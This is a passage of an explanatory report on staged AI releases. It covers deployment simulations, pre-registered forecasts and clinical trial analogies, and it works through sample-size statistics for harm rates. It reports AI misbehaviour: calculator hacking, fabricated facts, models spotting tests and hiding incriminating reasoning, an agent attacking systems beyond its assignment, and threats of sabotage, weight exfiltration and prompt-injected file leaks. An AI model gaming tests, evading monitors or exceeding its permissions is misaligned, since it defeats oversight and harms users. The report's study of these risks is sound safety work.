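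Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every version. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts and the old GPT-5.2 rates both correlate with the observed rates at just under 0.9 on a logarithmic scale.

For H3, the researchers searched the real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. If both assumptions hold, the search rules out, at 95% confidence, any new behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses. The evidence for the first assumption is weak. The team found in retrospect that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have caught calculator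 hacking, which first appeared in that model. But this was easy to catch because it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the launches they studied.

### What the registration protects against

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. Williams and colleagues say this was before the release, but their measurement window was set to open seven days after deployment and opened on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. The system card gives the same date. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, and in either case the team filed before any of the conversations it would use as outcomes took place.

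After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found one mistake that had weakened the hard-prompt baseline and a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Both corrections made their method compare less favorably with the alternatives, and they published the results at all three points.

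| Forecasts | Better than assuming no change? | Better than the hard-prompt tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Amended 20 April, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Amended, with both mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were made early enough to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not beat either baseline at the usual 5% significance level. The April forecasts came too late for that decision, but they are a fair test of whether the improved method works.

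Registration did protect against choosing the analysis to suit the result. The categories, measurement window, scoring rule and statistical tests all stayed as they were in March. Readers could have seen if the team had dropped calculator hacking or promoted the 92% figure to the main result. But the study's abstract mentions the win over the hard-prompt tests and omits the failure of the primary hypothesis, which appears only later in the paper.

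Registration gives less protection against information about the outcomes that reached the researchers before 20 April. The outcomes were accumulating on OpenAI's servers from 12 March, and outsiders have only the team's word that no one looked at them. Researchers might also have picked up hints from colleagues or user complaints about how GPT-5.4 was behaving, and these hints could have influenced which parts of the simulation they improved. There is no sign that this happened. A developer could rule out most such leaks by depositing the code and forecasts with an outside body before launch and having that body run the graders afterwards.

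### Where a simulation differs from real use

The sample contained only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use through the API. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats, in which case the sample understates misuse.

Use also changes over time. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions during these periods make the comparison less reliable. Replaying more recent conversations should help, but if the email agent gains the ability to pay bills, the developer has no earlier conversations about paying bills to replay. A simulation is therefore less informative for a stage that adds functions than for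 one that only adds users.

In the GPT-5.4 study, though, changes in use caused less error than differences between the simulation and the live product. After the release, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not. If the simulated conditions had matched the live product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated responses through different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

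Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions both depend on and change things outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to real mailboxes would risk the harms the team is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and asked another model, acting as judge, to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original session, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. That is encouraging, but forecasts matter most when the new agent does something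 very different from the old one, and the original session is less useful to the simulator in those cases.

The graders can also be wrong, and comparing the forecast with the rate observed after release will not reveal it. If a grader misses half of all lies, both rates will be half the true figure and will still agree. Many of the categories depend on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is better able to control this reasoning than its predecessor and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. A fall in detected deception could then mean only that the grader has less evidence to detect it. To check for this, the developer can plant known cases of deception among the simulated responses and count how many the grader catches.

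OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for forecasting rare harms in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer harms, developers still need hard prompts and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures.

Outside auditors have no access to a company's conversations, so the researchers tested WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is above chance but not accurate enough to settle a dispute over whether to go ahead with a release.

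### Models that recognize tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. According to OpenAI, it gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

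These averages come mostly from ordinary chats, so they do not show that a model is equally unlikely to suspect a test in the few conversations where it might do something seriously wrong. Newer models also seem to be more suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra also received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, with 34 compared to Sol's 73. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion and still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This check is sensible, but it removes only the tasks where suspicion appeared in the written reasoning.

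Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked systems outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so the institute could not tell whether Astra would also attack real systems. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Developers should report how often the model recognised it was being tested next to every pre-release harm rate, and should not treat a low harm rate as a reason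 to skip a small first stage.

### Forecasts without a pass mark

OpenAI did not tie the GPT-5.4 forecasts to a numerical release threshold or a stopping rule. It describes them as mainly a check for worrying deterioration, and says that if it had seen more deterioration in the most important categories, "we would investigate further", but does not specify how much more. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that simulations had informed some deployment decisions, but that the hard-prompt tests were the ones it currently used for launch decisions.

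A month later, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. It judged that the model still met its "safety bar" but gave no figure for the bar. A rate of 0.07% may well be tolerable, but without a stated threshold a reader can't tell whether 0.10% would have been too much. OpenAI also said that it could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation. It therefore could not properly complete the fifth step of the method. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and software working until the measurement window has closed.

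To tie a forecast to a decision, the developer sets a ceiling on the predicted rate of each harm, well below the acceptable rate to allow for the method's errors. If the forecast exceeds that ceiling, the first stage doesn't open. OpenAI points out that a large predicted increase may be an artifact of the simulation, but the delay from checking is less serious for the developer than ignoring a correct warning would be for users.

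The second number is how far the observed rate may exceed the forecast before the release stops. Suppose OpenAI had filed a rule to hold the release if any rate was more than three times its forecast. With the amended GPT-5.4 forecasts, calculator hacking, extremism and the encouragement of emotional reliance would have triggered the rule. A small first stage of 50,000 responses would have been enough to show that the calculator hacking forecast was too low, because the forecast implied about one case and the real rate about 18. The same stage would have produced only two or three cases of extremism, too few to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the excess was due to chance.

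## Ordering the stages: lessons from clinical trial phases

A forecast can keep a dangerous system from reaching its first users, but it doesn't determine who those users should be or how quickly others should follow. Drug developers have decades of practice deciding both. They give a new drug to a few people, then to more people of a different kind, and at each step they learn something they could not have learned from the one before.

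### The four phases

After laboratory and animal tests, a drug goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether the company may sell it, and often a fourth afterwards. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes phase I as a test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and phases II and III as tests of safety and effectiveness in people who have it. The participant numbers below are typical but vary widely between drugs.

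| Phase | Main question | Usual participants | What lets the drug move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | What doses can people tolerate? | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | A range of doses without unacceptable reactions |
| II | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred patients | Signs of benefit, tolerable side effects and a dose worth testing further |
| III | Do the benefits outweigh the harms, compared with a placebo or existing treatment? | Several hundred to several thousand patients | A regulator's approval, based on the whole record |
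| IV | Which rare or slow harms appear in ordinary use? | Thousands of patients or more, after approval | Nothing further to pass, though bad results can change the label or end sales |

Phase I is small because it is meant to find common and severe reactions before many people are at risk. A trial with eighty volunteers will almost certainly reveal a reaction that affects one person in ten, but it will miss one that affects one in a thousand about 92% of the time.

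In phase II, the company can look through the results freely to choose a dose, a group of patients and a main outcome. It then tests those choices in phase III on new patients, with a fixed hypothesis and a comparison group. If the company skipped phase II, it would have to guess the dose for its most expensive trial. Skipping phase III would mean using the same patients to form its hypothesis and to confirm it.

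### TGN1412 and the wait between doses

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells, in a private research unit on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Starting at 8 a.m., staff infused the men ten minutes apart, six with the drug and two with salt water (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*). According to Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had proved safe in animals.

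All six men who received the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of their infusions. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, although two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

Staff gave the eight infusions at ten-minute intervals, so the last man was infused 70 minutes after the first. The headaches began between 50 and 90 minutes after infusion. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when staff infused the last. If staff had waited two hours after the first dose of the drug, they would probably have spared the other five men who received it. Under the protocol, blood samples also went to an outside laboratory for analysis eight hours after infusion, so the doctors had no results while the reaction was developing.

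A British expert group led by Gordon Duff then recommended, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, that investigators give the first dose of such a drug to one person only and leave enough time for any reaction to develop. European regulators issued a guideline in 2007. They revised it after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts. The revised version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), covers the first human trials of a drug and other early ones. Its main rules for raising the dose are these:

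- One person in each group receives the drug first, and staff review that person's data before giving it to the rest. This is sentinel dosing. A second person may receive a placebo at the same time.
- The protocol states the largest permitted increase in dose from one group to the next, and a maximum exposure.
- Nobody in the next group receives the drug until staff have reviewed the safety data from the current group, together with the data from all earlier ones.
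- In healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group. It is enough that the drug possibly caused them.
- A company that has hit a stopping rule may not repeat that dose.
- The protocol can let the company lengthen a review when new data call for it, but shortening one always requires a formal amendment.

These rules stop a trial on less evidence than an ordinary statistical test would require. One serious reaction among six volunteers is weak evidence of the true rate, but it still stops the trial because the volunteers get no medical benefit to offset the risk.

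The mistake made at Northwick Park in 2006 is easy to repeat with software. A company can switch on a new function for 10,000 people with one command, leaving no interval between users. It could instead turn the function on for one team, wait, review the logs, and then continue with the others. This works only if the logs arrive in time to be useful, which the blood tests at Northwick Park did not.

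How long to wait depends on how slowly the harm develops. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks and showed no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of a phase II trial, one patient's liver failed, and the investigators stopped the drug for everyone. Patients continued to fall ill after that, and five died. If the email agent deletes an invoice, the user may not notice until the supplier complains a month later, so in a week-long stage that session would be recorded as a good one.

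### What a monitoring committee sees

Large trials with serious outcomes usually have a monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who review the results while the trial is running. They are independent of the company because it wants to sell the drug. Unlike the committee that judged heart attacks in the diabetes trials, the monitoring committee knows which treatment each group received.

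At each meeting, a statistician from outside the company shows the committee the deaths, the serious reactions and often the main outcome for each treatment group. The company and the treating doctors normally see only combined totals. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or stop. The company makes the final decision, but it would struggle to explain to a regulator why it had ignored advice to stop. Each look at the accumulating data adds to the risk that the committee will mistake chance for a real effect, so a written charter sets the schedule of looks and how strong the evidence must be.

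Suppose the email trial has produced three unauthorized deletions. The committee would know whether the new agent made all three, while the product team would know only the total. If the team also knew which agent made them, it might argue that one of them wasn't really a deletion.

Most first-in-human trials are too small and quick for such a committee, so the investigators and the company review each group themselves. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, written by a physician, lists monitoring committees among many independent bodies that are standard for drugs but not for AI.

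### From phases to AI stages

A staged AI release can follow roughly the same order.

| AI stage | Nearest clinical step | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, then silent running | Laboratory and animal tests | Is there already a reason to keep the system from users? |
| Staff use | Phase I | Does it have gross faults, and do logging and rollback work? |
| Small outside group | Phase II | What do people who didn't build it do with it, and which harms need counting? |
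| Larger comparison | Phase III | Is the rate of each declared harm below its limit? |
| General release with surveillance | Phase IV | Which rare, slow or unforeseen harms appear? |

In silent running, the new system handles live requests alongside the current one, but nobody sees its output or acts on it. The email agent would record that it would have deleted a message, and the message would stay where it was. Silent running can reveal delays or missing data in the live product that replaying old conversations cannot. It works less well for long tasks, because after the agent's first simulated deletion, the real mailbox still contains a message that the agent's later steps treat as deleted.

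The stage with the small outside group serves the same purpose as phase II. At this stage, the developer can revise the counting rule, try out graders and adjust the agent's settings, as long as it then tests the final version on fresh sessions in the larger comparison.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public even when only the developer's staff use it. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, and an agent with goals of its own could sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company. Staff use still looks like the easy stage, and many developers treat it as part of development. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argues that testing before sale makes sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers, but asks AI laboratories to test for dangerous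 capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum.

METR argues from hypothetical risks, but OpenAI has since had to pause a model because of what it did in limited staff use. Staff use is the smallest stage only by number of users. Engineers at an AI laboratory may give an agent access to the company's code and computing clusters, which no customer would grant it. Staff use therefore needs its own gate before it starts, with security for the weights and monitoring of the agent's actions already working. The laboratory could also apply sentinel dosing here, beginning with one team on an isolated system. Rollback at this stage is only partial because, as METR points out, ending internal use ends the risk of internal misuse, but someone can still steal the weights.

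### The dose has several dimensions

A drug's dose is mostly a matter of how much and how often. An AI release can grow in at least five ways.

| Dimension | Smaller dose | Larger dose |
|---|---|---|
| Users | One team | Every subscriber |
| Permissions | Read mail and write drafts | Send, delete and pay |
| Autonomy | The user approves every action | The user reads a weekly summary |
| Run time | A task of a few minutes | Days of unattended work |
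| Safeguards | All filters and monitors on | Some switched off for vetted users |

Each stage should change as few things about the deployment as possible. If a company goes from 1,000 users to 100,000 and removes the confirmation prompt in the same week, a rise in bad sessions could come from either change. The company would then have to reverse both changes or guess which one was responsible.

Changing one thing at a time can miss harms that require a combination of changes. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in an email telling an agent to forward a private file. The agent can leak the file this way only if it can both read strangers' emails and send mail. Five dimensions with three levels each give 243 combinations, far too many to test. The developer has to choose a path toward the release it wants and treat each new combination along the way as untested, even if it has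 tested the parts separately.

The European Medicines Agency allows side studies, such as tests of whether food changes a drug's effect, to run in parallel with the main sequence of rising single doses. The dose must be no higher than one that volunteers have already received, and the data from that dose must have been reviewed with no stopping rule met. A developer could likewise try payments early, with fewer users and less autonomy than it has already found acceptable.

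The size of each step should also depend on the kind of harm that could occur. The agency advises smaller increases where toxicity rises steeply with the dose, and tells companies to consider whether staff could detect an effect before it became serious or irreversible. By that standard, a company could fairly quickly expand the use of an agent that moves messages to a recoverable trash folder, but should be much slower with one that makes bank transfers.

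Medicine has been slow to raise AI's autonomy in particular. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) uses language models to classify 8,532 registered trials involving AI on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the AI runs silently. At the second it gives advice, at the third it is part of the workflow through automatic alerts or prioritization, and at the highest it can adjust treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Only 184 trials reached the highest level, and 68% of those were for controlling blood sugar, probably because a sensor shows the result of each decision within minutes. Few tasks for an AI agent provide feedback that quickly.

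### Early users differ from later ones

Healthy volunteers make good early subjects partly because they take no other medicines and their organs work, so they can tolerate a drug that would harm a patient. If researchers can foresee that patients will react differently from volunteers, the European Medicines Agency advises them to consider returning to single, gradually rising doses for the first group of patients.

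AI developers tend to do the reverse and add functions when they open a system to outsiders. Staff know the email agent's weaknesses and write clear instructions, while customers may have 40,000 unread messages and ask it to "sort this out". Under the European model, the developer would restore some limits when it moves to a new group of users, for example by bringing back the confirmation prompt, and then relax them again.

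The setting can matter as much as the people. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in a large study of past images. It failed in clinics in Thailand because poor lighting made it reject images and slow internet made it time out. A pilot in a well-equipped hospital might not have revealed either problem.

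Attackers are the hardest group to represent. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that drug trials are designed to test whether a product harms people who use it as intended, not how someone might use it to harm others. Trusted partners cannot stand in for attackers, because a low rate of misuse among them mainly shows that the developer chose them well.

The physician's remedy is to recruit attackers on the scale of a phase III trial. If 3,000 independent teams with a given skill and budget all failed to extract a dangerous capability, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such teams would succeed. At $1 million per team, that would cost about $3 billion. Cheaper attacks are easier to collect. An online game in which players try to trick a chatbot has drawn more than a million sessions.

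The calculation assumes that the teams are independent. Allergic reactions in different patients are independent, but a successful attacker can publish the method for thousands of others to copy. The 1 in 1,000 figure would therefore apply to a team working alone, and only until somebody succeeded. It would also be worth measuring how quickly the developer notices and blocks a working attack, since that determines how far the method spreads.

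Drugs also have a defined purpose, whereas the same language model can draft a will and interpret a rash. A company that wants to sell a heart drug for migraine generally has to run new trials. The physician argues that a model's breadth does not excuse weak testing, and that developers should narrow the permitted uses until they can collect conclusive data. That is realistic for an email agent, but a general chatbot would lose much of what people use it for. Its developer is more likely to state which tasks the evidence covers and monitor the rest closely.

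### Drug-style approval for frontier AI

So far, the developer has set its own gates and can ignore them. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the US Congress for something like the FDA to evaluate large-scale AI deployments. Carpenter and Ezell, who examine what that would take, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The testing and the veto support each other. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is likely to have a stricter standard than they do, and even a profitable drug company behaves well because it will need approval for its next product.

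This works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI meets poorly. A drug's molecule stays the same, so regulators know what the product is, but anyone along the supply chain can fine-tune an AI model or build it into new software. Nobody has settled how much change makes a new product. Toxicologists also know most of the ways a drug can damage the liver and can estimate their probabilities. An AI regulator may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone assign probabilities to them. Testers tend to look for scenarios they have already imagined, and Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the bank supervisors whose stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

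Someone could steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials can sit harmlessly on a shelf. The regulator might also fail to notice small or foreign developers. Carpenter and Ezell think the main obstacles are enforcement and, perhaps most importantly, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

Supporters of licensing have some answers, including several from Carpenter and Ezell themselves. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it. Drug regulation also began without most of the conditions it now relies on. The 1906 US law gave the government no veto over therapeutic drugs. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics developed. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and incident reports and add a veto later.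 Carpenter and Ezell recognize that, under this approach, the worst harms might occur before the regulator has finished learning.

Enforcement is less of a problem for a laboratory that wants to run its own releases as experiments, since it knows what it is building. Measurement is still as hard, because no stage can estimate the rate of a catastrophe that would happen once. Drug regulators often use surrogate endpoints, which are early signs such as tumour growth that stand in for illness or death. An AI developer could similarly count an agent's blocked attempts to leave its test environment as a surrogate for a successful escape. Whether this works depends on how closely blocked attempts are related to successful escapes, and researchers still dispute the value of approving drugs on surrogates.

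The last stage of drug testing, which follows approval, can go unfinished. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that five years after the FDA approved a set of drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Once a product is on the market, its maker has much less reason to finish testing it, and this will also be true of chatbots. A developer could make continued general access depend on completing the surveillance, for example by narrowing access automatically if the first report is late.

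### Trials of medical AI that keeps changing

Phase I trials take about 1.6 years on average and phase III trials 3.8, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. An AI model could be obsolete before it finished phase I. Medical AI researchers, who have to satisfy hospitals, have worked on this problem for longer than the frontier labs have.

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, call the usual approach linear, meaning that a team trains a model, freezes it, deploys it and perhaps updates it later. They argue that this suits language models badly, because users change a model's behaviour through their prompts and hospitals will soon have many models interacting at once. Their alternative, dynamic deployment, lets the system keep learning from patients' outcomes and users' corrections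 while the hospital monitors it continuously. They would test the whole system, including its users and its interface, on results that matter to patients.

They cite adaptive trials as a precedent, which for more than 30 years have used incoming results to decide which treatment the next patient gets. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those trials change how patients are assigned but not the drug itself, so every patient adds to what doctors know about it. When an AI system retrains itself mid-trial, later patients receive a different treatment from earlier ones. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, raises the same concern about adaptive trials of AI devices, where an update may put patients at risk before anyone has validated it.

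Dynamic deployment also conflicts with the advice to keep the email agent unchanged through a stage. A developer could reconcile the two by testing the updating process instead of a single version. The hypothesis would then be that the agent, updated weekly under stated rules, stays below 1 bad session in 10,000 in every month of the trial. This is harder to establish because each month needs enough sessions of its own, and a good average across the trial would not make up for one bad update. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that continual learning may be too risky for surgical robots and for fully autonomous systems, an exception that could cover many of the agents AI companies now sell.

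Reusing old evidence is another way to save time. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE, in which researchers apply a new model to patient records from an earlier trial. Where the new model makes the same prediction as the old one, doctors would presumably have treated the patient in the same way, so the outcome can count as evidence about the new model. The paper includes a checklist of conditions for reuse and describes tests of the design on mammograms, heart recordings and sepsis records. The design suits models that produce a single risk score. Two versions of an email agent will rarely take the same 40 actions in the same order, so far less of the old evidence could be reused.

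Other proposals keep the stages and specify the gates between them. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, set out four phases for AI tools in osteoporosis care:

1. Developers validate each tool separately.
2. The system runs silently, recording what it would have recommended, which safety checks would have stopped it and how often it disagreed with clinicians.
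3. Clinicians use it in a prospective study and keep the final say.
4. After deployment, the hospital monitors it, with triggers declared in advance for suspending or retiring a tool.

Every move between phases needs acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure and a record of unresolved risks. Xu and colleagues add that success in silent running does not by itself justify live use. They have proposed this design but not yet shown that it works.

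*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, also places silent trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts before broad release. It calls for clinicians and developers to jointly set numerical passing thresholds at each gate, based on the risk of the particular use. It gives no example threshold, so it is hard to judge how strict Google's own gates would be.

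Most medical AI is at the early stages. Rokach classed 38% of the registered trials as tests on past data and 21% as silent trials, so fewer than half had reached a point where the AI could affect anyone's care. The trials were small, with a median of 193 participants. If none of 193 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

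## Deciding how much use a stage needs

If a harm never appears in *n* independent uses of a system, its true rate is, at 95% confidence, at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, a trial of 193 patients with no serious harm is still consistent with a serious-harm rate of up to 1.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations without a single complication. A developer can use the rule in reverse to work out how many harm-free uses a stage needs to rule out a given rate of harm.

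### The rule of three

Suppose each use causes the harm with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other uses. The chance of getting through one use without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

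To show that the rate of harm is below some limit, a team therefore needs a run of uses without harm, numbering about 3 divided by that limit. If the team allows one harm, it needs about 4.7 divided by the limit. The last column below assumes 1,000 users who each run five sessions a day.

| Limit on the harm rate | Sessions needed with no harm | Sessions needed with one harm | Time for the clean run |
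|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 16 years |

These sizes apply only if the team judges the result once, at the end, because repeated looks at the data give a bad system more chances to pass.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, a clean run this long would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that claim would require a starting belief about the rate, which the rule of three doesn't include.

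A stage of the minimum size also holds back many good systems. If a system's true rate of harm is a fifth of the limit, the team will still see at least one harm, and so hold the system back, 45% of the time. If the team runs the stage 2.6 times as long and allows up to three harms, the same system passes 93% of the time, while a system exactly at the limit still passes only 5% of the time. The team can use its pre-release forecast as a rough guide to the rate it should plan for.

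### Driving to Safety

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. With *C* for the level of confidence and *R* for the probability of driving one mile without a death, the distance needed is:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln *R*

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before testers could conclude with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

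Harder claims take far longer to demonstrate. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. To show a 5% improvement, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. The human benchmark would also change during the test, since the death rate for human driving fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

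Carmakers struggle to get enough miles, but language models accumulate use much faster. A model that answers a billion requests a day passes 30 million in under an hour. However, it reaches that rate only after general release, when the people whom a small stage was meant to protect are already using it. An AI developer can therefore get enough use whenever it likes, but only by giving up that protection.

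### What a clean test can prove

The same arithmetic limits what developers can learn from hard-prompt tests before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result on such a test should shift belief between two possibilities, an elevated harm rate, *p*(high), and an acceptable one, *p*(low). The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is under each:

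Likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*(high)) ÷ (1 − *p*(low))]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold. Kaur sets *p*(low) at half of *p*(high), since safety reports most often claim an improvement of that size. With τ (tau) for the ratio that the developer wants to reach, the number of clean prompts it needs is approximately:

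*n* ≈ −ln τ ÷ [*p*(high) − *p*(low)]

At an elevated rate of 1%, a tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 prompts by the exact formula, so AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, a clean run through the same 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.77, which should lower a 50% belief that the model is dangerous to about 44%.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and asks only that a clean result halve the odds, it cannot get useful evidence about harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. By the same formula, the limit for a tenfold shift is about 4.6 in 100,000.

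The required shift in the odds depends on how much worse an unsafe release would be than a needless delay. A regulator that considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse, and starts from even odds, needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

These limits apply to prompts that do a poor job of distinguishing dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose an expert team would extract a dangerous capability from 90% of models that have it, and appear to extract it from 10% of models that don't. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that a model has the capability by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and a laboratory has to measure its own by running the same procedure on a model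 known to have the capability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts send, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

Benchmark prompts also differ from the prompts people write in real use. Kaur found that prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of ordinary chatbot queries. A live stage avoids this problem, at least for its own users.

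### Correlated uses and missed incidents

The rule of three assumes that each use fails or succeeds independently of the others, but failures tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that makes an autonomous vehicle commit several mistakes in a row. Kaur found a similar problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half its responses. A prompt that draws a bad response once will probably do so again, so these responses provide less information than responses to 1,640 different prompts would.

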